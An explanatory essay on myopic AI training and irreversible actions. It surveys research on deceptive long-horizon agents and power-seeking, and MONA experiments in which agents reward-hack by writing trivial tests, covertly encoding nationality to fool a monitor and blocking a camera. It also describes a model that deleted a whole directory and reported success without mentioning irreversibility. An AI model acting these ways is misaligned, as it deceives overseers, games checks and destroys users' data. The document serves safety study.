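# Irreversible high-impact actions by AI systems without long-term goals

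## What is a myopic AI, and which dangers is myopia meant to remove?

A myopic AI is an AI system whose objective counts only what happens in its current step or episode. An episode is a bounded stretch of activity, such as one task or conversation, over which developers score the system's performance. AI safety researchers have proposed myopia specifically to guard against capable systems that pursue aims far in the future and deceive or resist people who stand in the way. But a system without such aims can also cause lasting harm. In a single step, an AI agent can delete the only copy of a database or release a program that copies itself, and the effects continue after the episode ends. How far myopia protects against such steps depends on exactly what it restricts.

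### Reward, episodes and horizons

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system learns by trial and error from scores. An agent is a system that observes a situation, takes an action and then observes the situation that results. After an action the training process issues a reward, a number that stands for how good the action or its result was. Training then adjusts the agent so that actions leading to a high total become more likely. That total is the return, and its usual form is

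$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an action taken now brings a reward of 100 ten steps later. That reward adds about 90 to the return with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 35 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0$ it adds nothing, because every term after the first is zero and the return equals $r_0$.

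An agent's horizon is how far into the future its objective counts outcomes. The formula allows two ways of shortening it. Setting gamma to 0 leaves only the reward for the next action. Cutting the sum at $T$ is less strict, because the agent can still give up reward at one step for more at a later step of the same episode, but nothing after the episode counts, even if gamma is 1. Both count as myopia, but a fifty-step episode leaves room for a fairly elaborate plan. Some familiar training is already close to the stricter form. When raters score a chatbot's replies one at a time and developers train the model to raise those scores, a reply gets no reward from later turns of the conversation.

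### The case for a short horizon

An agent whose objective counts outcomes years away has reason to seek money, computing power and access to other systems, because these make almost any such outcome easier to reach. It also has reason to avoid being switched off, which would make those outcomes harder to reach. If people would correct the agent on seeing what it aims at, it has reason to behave well while they can correct it, and to stop when they no longer can. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has worked this argument out premise by premise. Each of these behaviors requires a sacrifice now and brings a benefit only later. An agent whose objective ends with the episode never gets that benefit, so it lacks this reason to act in these ways.

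In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues base a policy proposal on this reasoning. They argue that "long-term planning agents" have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, whether or not developers used reinforcement learning to make them. They also think testing is unlikely to uncover this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They conclude that the rules should bar developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that regulators look instead at how far an agent operates on its own. Both proposals tie danger to the length of either the plan or the unsupervised run, so neither seems to identify a short-sighted agent that does something ruinous in its first action.

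*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper by Michael Cohen and other co-authors, describes an agent called BoMAI that works inside a closed room. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI receives no more reward after that. The paper argues that ordinary reward-maximizing agents would eventually seek arbitrary power in the world to control their own reward. BoMAI has nothing to gain from such power because its episode would end before any plan in the outside world could succeed. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that in the limit BoMAI becomes both as intelligent as a human and "unambitious". It offers only informal arguments for the period before the limit, and it acknowledges that the design is not practical.

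Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, became interested in myopia through the problem of deception. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) describe deception as giving up reward now for reward later. A model that hides its real aims during training gives up acting on them right away in the hope of acting on them after release. A model that never makes such trades should have no reason to deceive anyone. Most of the post, though, is about how this approach can fail.

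### Why myopic training may not produce a myopic model

Xu and Hubinger separate myopic training, a property of the objective that developers optimize, from what they call myopic cognition, a property of the resulting model. They admit that nobody yet has a precise account of myopic cognition. Training adjusts a network until its behavior scores well, but it does not copy the objective into the network. A model with long-term goals may therefore score as well in every episode as a model without them, as long as good behavior serves those goals for now.

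In their toy example, pressing a button gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that values only current reward should press it, and one that refrains gives up reward now for a gain later, as a deceptive agent does. Yet an agent with $\gamma = 0$ might also refrain. Suppose the agents in successive episodes all reason alike, and each knows it. An agent that presses can then be confident that its predecessor pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9. An agent that refrains can be confident that its predecessor refrained, which leaves it with 0. Refraining therefore gives the agent 9 more reward within its own episode.

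Uncertainty about the current step can produce the same behavior. Suppose the −10 instead falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it gives probability $p$ to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth $1 - 10p$, which is negative when $p$ exceeds 10%. A model unsure whether it is still in training is in a similar position. Knowing that a system is myopic is also never enough to show that it is safe, because any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective. For example, an agent could be perfectly myopic in pursuing the goal "do not press the button". Xu and Hubinger doubt that this last worry will matter much in practice.

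These arguments concern idealized reasoners, but there is experimental evidence for a more mundane version of the problem. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earned more reward in the current round, while cooperating helped the agent in the next. With gamma at 0, the agent should always defect, and under plain training methods it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. This could produce high rates of cooperation. No single learner's objective had changed, but the selection took account of results over a longer period, so it favored learners that happened to increase their own future reward. Q-learning, a standard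 algorithm with no such outer selection, sometimes failed the paper's tests too.

Krueger and colleagues fixed the simple cases by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its earlier actions. This remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The experiments were very small and show only that the failure can happen. Still, they suggest that every process that selects among models needs a short horizon, which would seem to include a company keeping whichever version of its chatbot brings users back next month.

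### MONA: an experiment in short-sighted training

The most developed attempt to put myopia into practice is Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns the reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, and the high return requires at least two of them together. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect the multi-step kind to become very hard to detect as systems improve, because early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones and the agent may reach situations that no human evaluator has seen before.

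MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation $s$ the agent learns to take the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

and nothing beyond it. The term $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward. The term $r^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing what the action leads to. All the foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and a plan that the overseer cannot follow earns no approval for its opening move.

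The MONA paper proves that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning can gain by controlling every later state and reward in its episode, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by controlling its current state and its two current rewards. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. The paper also shows that the method need not produce a weak agent, because if the approval reflects how valuable an action would be with an expert continuing from there, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert.

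To test the idea, the MONA paper builds three environments and trains agents in each with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards. The two methods differ only in whether rewards from later steps are also used to train earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It collected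 less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

The second environment concerned loan applications. The model first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A separate monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision in 70% of cases and nationality indicated it in all of them. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to decide by the tone. When the researchers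 switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the switch made no real difference to it.

The third was a toy world on a 4×4 grid, where an agent pushes two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the intended behavior is to deliver one box. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver both. The researchers varied the horizon from one step to the full fifty. The one-step agent did not learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, at some horizon it still performed well without cheating. They also started one set of runs from an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating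 out. This is evidence that MONA changes which behavior earns the most reward, and does not merely keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

By the looser definition of myopia, the ordinary agents in these experiments were already myopic, because their objective covered only a single episode of two to fifty steps. They still cheated in all three environments. Ending the objective with the episode removes the reason to plan beyond it, but doesn't prevent plans that can be completed within it.

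The protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested an approval score computed by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and grading its decision. The agent went back to covertly using nationality, because it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. They conclude that approval must be based on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, never on how it turns out.

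An independent researcher has since begun to test this dependence. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first confirmed the original grid-world figures using the data that the DeepMind team had released, without rerunning the experiment. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% reward hacking, while MONA with perfect approval had 0.0% hacking and 99.9% intended behavior. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, made from two classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to belong to intended or to cheating behavior. The best run showed no hacking, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath also used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, where the original used about a million, and mostly ran each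 configuration once. In addition, a classifier for cheating needs examples that somebody has recognized as cheating, but MONA was meant to cope with cheating that nobody recognizes. It is still unknown how MONA performs at full scale with an imperfect overseer.

### What MONA leaves in place

MONA removes the incentive that training gives for multi-step cheating, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee a model will never cheat over several steps. A model may have acquired a tendency to cheat this way elsewhere in its training, and a short-sighted agent can accidentally take the first step of a longer trick because that step is rewarded immediately. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for tricks. MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that baffled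 expert observers, and an overseer who could not see the point of that move would not have approved it. Because of this loss of performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and patch. They wrote that it may become necessary, though not sufficient, for models that look capable of copying themselves.

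MONA does not help against single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the agent could still have looked at the expected outputs of its tests and written them straight into the code, which takes one step and no planning. The MONA paper argues that single steps are usually easier to judge, provided that designers keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate. It adds that each step must also be safely smaller than one with which the agent could have "an unacceptably dangerous effect". The paper notes that this may allow quite long steps for weak agents. It may be a severe constraint for very capable ones, though nobody knows how severe.

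That condition concerns what an action does in the world, which doesn't depend on $\gamma$ or on when an episode ends. Those only determine which rewards count toward the return. If an agent with $\gamma = 0$ wipes the only copy of a hospital's records, they are gone for every later episode too. Limiting what an agent cares about doesn't limit how long its effects last, so it remains an open question what, if anything, myopia does about a single irreversible action.

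## When is an action irreversible?

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state in time and with acceptable effort and expense. By this definition, deleting a hospital's records is irreversible if the agent wipes the only copy, but not if a second copy remains, although the agent may have typed the same command in both cases. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends partly on the people and systems around the agent.

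### Getting back to the earlier state

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have a yes-or-no test. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harm by AI agents that use software tools, gives the classical form: an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. Other researchers have turned this into a matter of degree. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

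$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_{\pi}(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing the agent's actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes from $x$ to $y$ under that policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, a state 500 steps away has less than 0.01, and a state the agent can never return to has exactly 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and $R$ is the probability that the agent ever gets back if it follows the best policy for doing so. Because $\gamma_r$ is separate from the discount factor in the agent's own objective, an observer can use reachability to assess an agent that maximizes only its next reward.

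The formula covers only what the agent itself can do. If an agent locks itself out of a server, the unlocked state has a reachability of 0 for the agent, but an administrator with a key can fix the problem in a minute. The formula can also overstate reversibility, as when an agent could withdraw an order it has just placed but its episode ends first. For safety, an action should count as reversible only if someone the affected people can rely on is able to restore the earlier state. Criminals who encrypt a company's files for ransom could decrypt them within the hour, but the attack shouldn't count as reversible, because the company can't rely on them to do it.

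Some actions become irreversible only after a delay. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase breaks. A check right after the action would find the vase whole, and someone could still lift it off. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how events would unfold from there if the agent did nothing more. Restoration can also come too late. A hospital may recover its records after a week, but that does not help a patient who got the wrong drug on the second day.

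The earlier state is sometimes the wrong standard, because the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Another of their examples is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry customer eats the dish that reaches the end of the belt. After that, nothing the agent does can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for this would have an incentive to keep the dish from the customer. It is fairer to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and to attribute an irreversible change to an action only if the change would not otherwise have occurred.

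A definition of reversibility also should not require a return to the exact earlier state. Krakovna and colleagues describe a grid world in which a box blocks the agent's way. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push it back later, but it then stands on the other side of the box and cannot get both back to their original places. Under the strict test, this harmless push is as irreversible as pushing the box into a corner where it stays stuck. A usable definition has to compare states only in the respects that people care about, such as the contents of a database, and somebody has to choose those respects.

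### Backups, costs and refunds

Preparation can make an irreversible action reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design for AI agents in which the system takes a snapshot of the affected resource before it overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. If the action turns out to be harmful, the system restores the snapshot. This works only for resources the system controls, so *Parallax* recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions that affect anything else.

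Restoring a file may not undo what followed from the change. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out, and canceling an agent's request to a piece of software does not remove data that somebody has copied. It recommends describing an undo in terms of which consequences it reverses. For example, a backup restores deleted records but doesn't make leaked records private again. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2018) notes that outsiders may also never know whether a repair was enough. A leak victim who is told that all the copies are gone, for example, may never know whether that is true.

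Reversibility is a matter of degree that depends on cost and the time allowed. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that people can often restore damaged land to its original state, sometimes at a prohibitive cost, and suggests that there may be a continuum between the reversible and the irreversible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a change irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. By that standard, the loss of an ice sheet can be irreversible within a human lifetime but reversible over geological time.

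Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, call this the relative sense of the word. They distinguish it from a categorical sense, in which no return is possible, as with extinction. They reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the terms, and 74.7% gave no definition. In AI safety too, a claim that an agent's actions are "reversible" means little without a cost and a deadline for undoing them.

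People may also leave an action in place when they could undo it. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about construction projects that officials approve without a proper environmental review. Officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to stop one that has barely begun, so a late review may change nothing, even though demolition remains physically possible. People could likewise become less likely to undo an AI agent's work once others have built on it.

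Compensation is a second action, such as a refund, that offsets the first but leaves some difference behind. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course in the middle of a task, classes an action as irreversible only if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. This standard is looser than requiring restoration. It works well for money, because one dollar is as good as another, but badly when the thing lost has no substitute. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also observes that a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

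### Irreversible and serious are different properties

Most irreversible actions are harmless. For example, a person who sends a greeting cannot make the reader forget it. An outage that stops a company's payments for a day may cost it a great deal, but it is mostly reversible because the service comes back and customers pay the next morning.

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Renaming a file | A day-long outage of a payment service |
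| **Irreversible** | Sending a greeting | Deleting the only copy of a hospital's records |

A single step is dangerous when it falls in the bottom right cell, and circumstances can move an action there. For example, a day-long outage of an emergency telephone line may cause deaths, which would make it irreversible in the respect that matters most, even if every machine works again the next day.

Sunstein gives the removal of a wisdom tooth as an example of a permanent but harmless loss, which calls for no special precautions to prevent it. He compares this to the law on preliminary injunctions, court orders that halt an activity before trial. To get one, a plaintiff must show that the harm would be serious as well as irreparable.

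Reachability alone does not capture this distinction. A harm measure of $1 - R$, where $R$ is the reachability of the state used for comparison, gives any irreversible action the maximum of 1 when $\gamma_r = 1$, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also measure how many other states an action puts out of reach, and use the result as a penalty in training. This distinguishes the box in the corner from the box that the agent can still move. It is still a rough measure of impact, because it weights every lost state equally, and people would mind losing some states far more than others.

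### Why irreversibility changes the right choice

Irreversibility also matters before anyone knows whether an action will turn out badly. Suppose an agent is about to convert a company's only customer database to a new format. The conversion has a 0.9 probability of working, which would gain the company 10 units of value, and a 0.1 probability of corrupting the data, which would lose it 50. The agent could instead wait a day for a test that shows whether the conversion will work. Waiting would cut the gain to 8, but the agent would leave the database alone if the test predicted corruption. The company could also have made a backup, which would let it undo a bad conversion at a loss of 1 before any further harm followed.

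| Choice | Conversion works (0.9) | Conversion fails (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, no backup | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait for the test | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Act now, with backup | 10 | −1 | 8.9 |

Waiting is better by 3.2 without a backup, but acting now is better by 1.7 with one. The odds and the gain from success are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the loss involved in undoing a failure. Waiting becomes the better choice when that loss exceeds 18, the point at which both choices have the same expected value ($9 - 0.1 \times 18 = 7.2$).

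Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. In the example, waiting has an option value of $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, the expected loss it avoids, and gives up an expected gain of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule that an irreversible project should be undertaken only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of waiting.

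The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In Sunstein's account, they considered whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging when the authorities could not yet assess the costs and benefits. They concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Fisher later listed three conditions for making this adjustment: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect of learning more with time, and an alternative that people cannot reverse.

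All three conditions matter in the database example. Without the test, waiting would only reduce the gain, and converting the next day would be worth $0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 50 = 2.2$, less than the 4 from acting at once. A planner who replaces the uncertain outcome with its average makes this comparison and goes ahead, overlooking that the test would prevent the bad case. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even for a decision maker who is indifferent to risk. His example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. But uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of a fully reversible decision, according to *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*.

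The result favoring caution is less secure when the choice is how much to do instead of whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Deleting a database or releasing a program is usually an all-or-nothing step, so the simple version of the result seems a reasonable guide.

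A myopic agent with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to option value, because the 7.2 from waiting arrives a step later. It compares 4 for acting with 0 for waiting, and it acts. If the corruption shows up only after the current step, the agent ignores that loss too and values acting at 9. A short horizon therefore removes the reason to wait along with the reasons for deception, unless the reward for the current step includes something for waiting, as an overseer's approval could.

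### Every choice forecloses something

Sunstein raises the objection that every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he cannot get the afternoon back. If a government builds a highway in May, nobody can use the land for anything else that May, even if a later government removes the road. Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and Buhr and colleagues note that no real process is completely reversible in the thermodynamic sense. In both Sunstein's sense and the thermodynamic one, the word covers every action, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

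He answers that people who worry about irreversible harm mean something narrower, a large and lasting change for the worse. *Revisable by Design* addresses the same problem for AI agents by leaving elapsed time out of the state that an agent might restore, arguing that it doesn't affect whether the agent should undo an action. That seems right for most purposes, but elapsed time does matter when people suffer harm in the meantime.

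Sunstein then gives two accounts of what makes irreversible harm special. In the economic account, the harm is special because it takes away flexibility, and option value measures how much people should pay to keep that flexibility. In the account from environmental ethics, the loss of a species is irreversible because no other good is of the same kind. People still make trade-offs about such goods and will pay only so much to protect them, but money does not replace them. This second account explains why no payment can make up for a death the way a refund makes up for a mistaken purchase, but it gives no formula for how much caution is due.

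The economic account led Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, to propose the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option to prevent it later. But he accepts that precautions can also have irreversible effects. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and a country that gives up fossil fuels may turn to nuclear power, which has lasting risks. He also cites a court ruling that the usual presumption in favor of injunctions did not apply to a logging road, because stopping the road would have prevented the removal of diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests. Similarly, if an AI agent stops to ask permission before disconnecting an infected computer, the infection may reach the rest of the network while it waits.

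Sunstein responds by comparing the likelihood and size of the irreversible losses on each side. In the database example, the day's delay is also irreversible, but it loses only 2 if the conversion would have worked, whereas acting at once loses 50 if the conversion fails. If the delay had cut the gain to 4, waiting would have been worth only 3.6, and converting at once would have been better. The argument therefore supports accepting a limited loss to avoid an irreversible step, but not banning all such steps, which would prevent an agent from even sending a greeting.

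## Why can an AI with no long-term goal take a ruinous step?

A myopic AI has no reason to plan a disaster years ahead, but it can still take the step that causes one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some single steps have large effects that nobody can reverse.
2. A myopic agent can take such a step.
3. A myopic agent's objective gives no weight to effects after the episode.
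4. Therefore, myopia alone does not prevent the harm.

*POLAR* points out that agents can now start payments, complete bookings and change customer records in live systems. Once a mistaken action takes effect there, the agent can't repair it by reasoning further.

Whether a myopic agent can take a ruinous step depends on its access and skill. A short horizon changes how the agent ranks its available actions but doesn't remove any of them. Developers could stop a particular agent from deleting data by denying it permission, but then the missing permission, rather than the short horizon, would protect the data.

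The premise about the objective follows from the definition of myopia, with two qualifications. An agent with an episode-long horizon still has a reason to avoid harm that appears before the episode ends. The reward for the current step can include an overseer's forecast, as in MONA.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI on human feedback, favors myopic agents but acknowledges that they leave the user responsible for avoiding long-term negative consequences.

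*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only $N$ steps ahead. One advantage, according to the paper, is that mistakes in how the reward function values the far future have no immediate effect on safety. But the agent also ignores correct values for the far future. If the designers rate the loss of an archive as terrible, but the loss comes more than $N$ steps after the action that causes it, their rating won't stop the agent.

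This conclusion does not imply that the harm is likely, or that a myopic agent is as dangerous as a far-sighted one.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can finish a task in two ways. Action A earns a reward of 1.0. Action B earns 1.1, perhaps because it is faster, but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 after the episode ends.

| | Reward in the episode | Expected loss afterwards | Full expected value |
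|---|---|---|---|
| **Action A** | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Action B** | 1.1 | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 | −98.9 |

The myopic agent compares 1.1 with 1.0 and chooses B, although A is better by 99.9 over the whole future. B would be better only if the chance of the loss were below 0.1 / 10,000, or one in 100,000.

Further training makes the agent more likely to take B. Each episode in which it does so earns a reward of 1.1, even if a loss follows, because the episode is scored before the loss occurs. An agent that takes B in 100 episodes gains 10 in extra reward and has a 63% chance of causing at least one loss ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

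An agent that discounts the future still counts later losses, but gives them less weight. An expected loss of 100 that comes $k$ steps later counts as $100\gamma^k$. The agent prefers B only when this is less than the 0.1 that B gains, so $\gamma^k$ must be below 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that happens when the loss is at least 66 steps away, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ when it is at least 688 steps away. An objective that covers only the current episode ignores the loss even if it comes one step after the episode ends.

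A longer horizon helps only if the objective penalizes the loss. If the damage falls on other people and the objective measures something else, an agent that gives full weight to the future will also take B. Writing an objective that counts everything people care about may be very hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Under those conditions, specifying a safe objective would take a prohibitively large amount of information. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that replacing a myopic agent with a far-sighted one could replace occasional accidents with something worse.

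### By error, on request, or for reward

An AI with no long-term goal can take a ruinous step without wanting its consequences. It may do so by mistake, because a user asked it to, or because the step earns reward now.

An AI can take a ruinous step by mistake, without having a bad objective. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when autonomous agents should decline to act, contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can notice and discard, with the same mistake by an agent with access to tools, which can permanently change the outside world. Mistakes also build on one another. If an agent assumes something at its second step without checking, its later steps rest on that assumption, and an early irreversible action limits which corrections are still possible. For example, an agent might assume that a folder holds copies when it holds the originals, and delete them to tidy up.

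Far-sighted agents make this kind of error too, but one that cares about next month's records has a reason to check the folder first. An agent whose objective ends today has a reason to check only if someone rewards it for checking.

A careless or malicious request can also lead to a ruinous step. In one example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, Google's Gemini 3 Flash received instructions that began with making an archive copy of a single file and ended with permanently deleting every file and folder in the documents directory. The sudden change of scale was a strong sign of a mistake. The model deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success without mentioning that the deletion couldn't be undone.

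*AgentAbstain* attributes the deletion to the instruction alone, because the model never considered whether the user intended something so sweeping. The study also describes "accidental safety", in which circumstances in the environment happen to prevent the harm. A tester who looks only at the outcome could record such a run as safe, although the agent did nothing to make it so. These cases show that models can fail in this way, but they don't establish how often. Still, myopia doesn't obviously help, because a model usually earns approval in the current episode by carrying out the user's instruction.

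The remaining possibility is that the step earns reward, like action B. Suppose developers reward an agent for freeing storage space, and the largest files are the only logs that could explain last week's break-in. Deleting them earns the reward immediately. This seems the most worrying of the three possibilities, because a step that earns slightly more reward than the safe alternative becomes more common with every round of training. An ordinary error has no particular connection with reward and may even reduce it.

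### Leverage that other people built

How much damage a ruinous step does depends mostly on what people built beforehand. An agent can destroy ten years of work by deleting a database in a second because a company spent ten years filling it. A faulty program can reach thousands of machines because somebody connected them and set them to install new software automatically. A false alarm could start a nuclear war only because governments keep weapons ready to launch.

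An ambitious agent that starts with nothing needs a long horizon, because it has to acquire money, access and influence over many steps. An agent that people have already connected to a payment system or a power grid can skip those steps, so a single action can have an effect that would otherwise take a long campaign.

Leverage also reduces how much the agent has to understand. An agent would need to know something about a thousand companies to attack them deliberately, but it can harm them by accident just by publishing something that their systems pick up. A single ruinous step may therefore require only modest competence, provided that the surrounding systems are powerful and nobody checks the step before it takes effect.

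### Searching for such a step and coming upon one

One reply is that a far-sighted agent would be much more dangerous, because it could search for a ruinous step, prepare for it and hide the preparation, whereas a myopic agent would only come across one by chance.

As a rough calculation, suppose that one in 100,000 of the steps open to an agent is ruinous. An agent that chooses without regard to whether a step is ruinous has about a 1% chance of taking a ruinous one over 1,000 steps. An agent that benefits from the ruin and is good at searching could find such a step almost every time, and it could wait until the backups were offline or disable them itself. Ordinary precautions work much better against accidents, because accidents aren't directed at the weakest safeguard.

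Several sources support this comparison. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that if humans ever had to fight a myopic agent, they could exploit its myopia. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that, among AIs that pursue whatever behavior training reinforces, those that care about the return on a single action might be less likely to take over than those that care about a whole episode. Redwood Research's later analysis, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, warns that it is speculation about the future and that much of it might be wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that myopic training significantly reduces the scope for specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a gap between what its designers specified and what they wanted.

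Farquhar and colleagues also worry more about planned tricks than accidental ones, and they found it hard to prove that a short horizon rules out the longer tricks. They describe a decision problem in which a less myopic agent gets a lower total return than a more myopic one, because the choice that looks good in the short term also happens to be the best in the long term. A longer horizon therefore does not always improve results, and an agent's horizon alone does not determine how its actions turn out.

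The comparison between the two kinds of agent seems right, but it is only partly reassuring. The 1% figure assumes that ruinous steps have no connection with reward. If the ruinous step brings 0.1 more reward than the alternatives, as action B does, the myopic agent takes it once it has learned this in training. Even if only one step in every 100,000 were ruinous, agents that together take a million steps a day would take about ten ruinous steps daily. Real rates might be far lower, but rare accidents can still happen often in a large deployment.

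### Turner's conjecture

How much protection myopia offers also depends on how much of the danger comes from agents seeking power. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a six-premise argument that creating highly capable agents will lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Alex Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* makes a more general claim: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

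Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want, so losing a game of Go to a computer does not qualify, even if someone minds a great deal. He calls a goal aligned if the policies that serve it best do what people want. The best policies, in his sense, are Blackwell-optimal, which means they remain optimal as the agent cares more and more about the future (as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1).

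He supports the conjecture with two claims. First, as long as people keep control over the future, their long-term prospects remain reasonably good, because with time, energy and resources they can recover from most setbacks. Second, an agent realistically has a reason to take that control away only to gain power for its own goal. He is fairly sure of this second claim, which excludes "evil" agents that value harm for its own sake. If both claims hold, an agent without power-seeking incentives would seldom have a reason to cause a catastrophe, and myopia would remove most of the danger.

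However, the conjecture does not show this, because it is about the optimal policies of agents with long horizons. An error is not part of any optimal policy, so the conjecture gives no estimate of how much harm errors cause. It also doesn't cover a ruinous request from a user, or a step that is best only for an agent that ignores the future. Turner adds that he is considering a single capable AI, not the wider consequences of many people deploying such agents.

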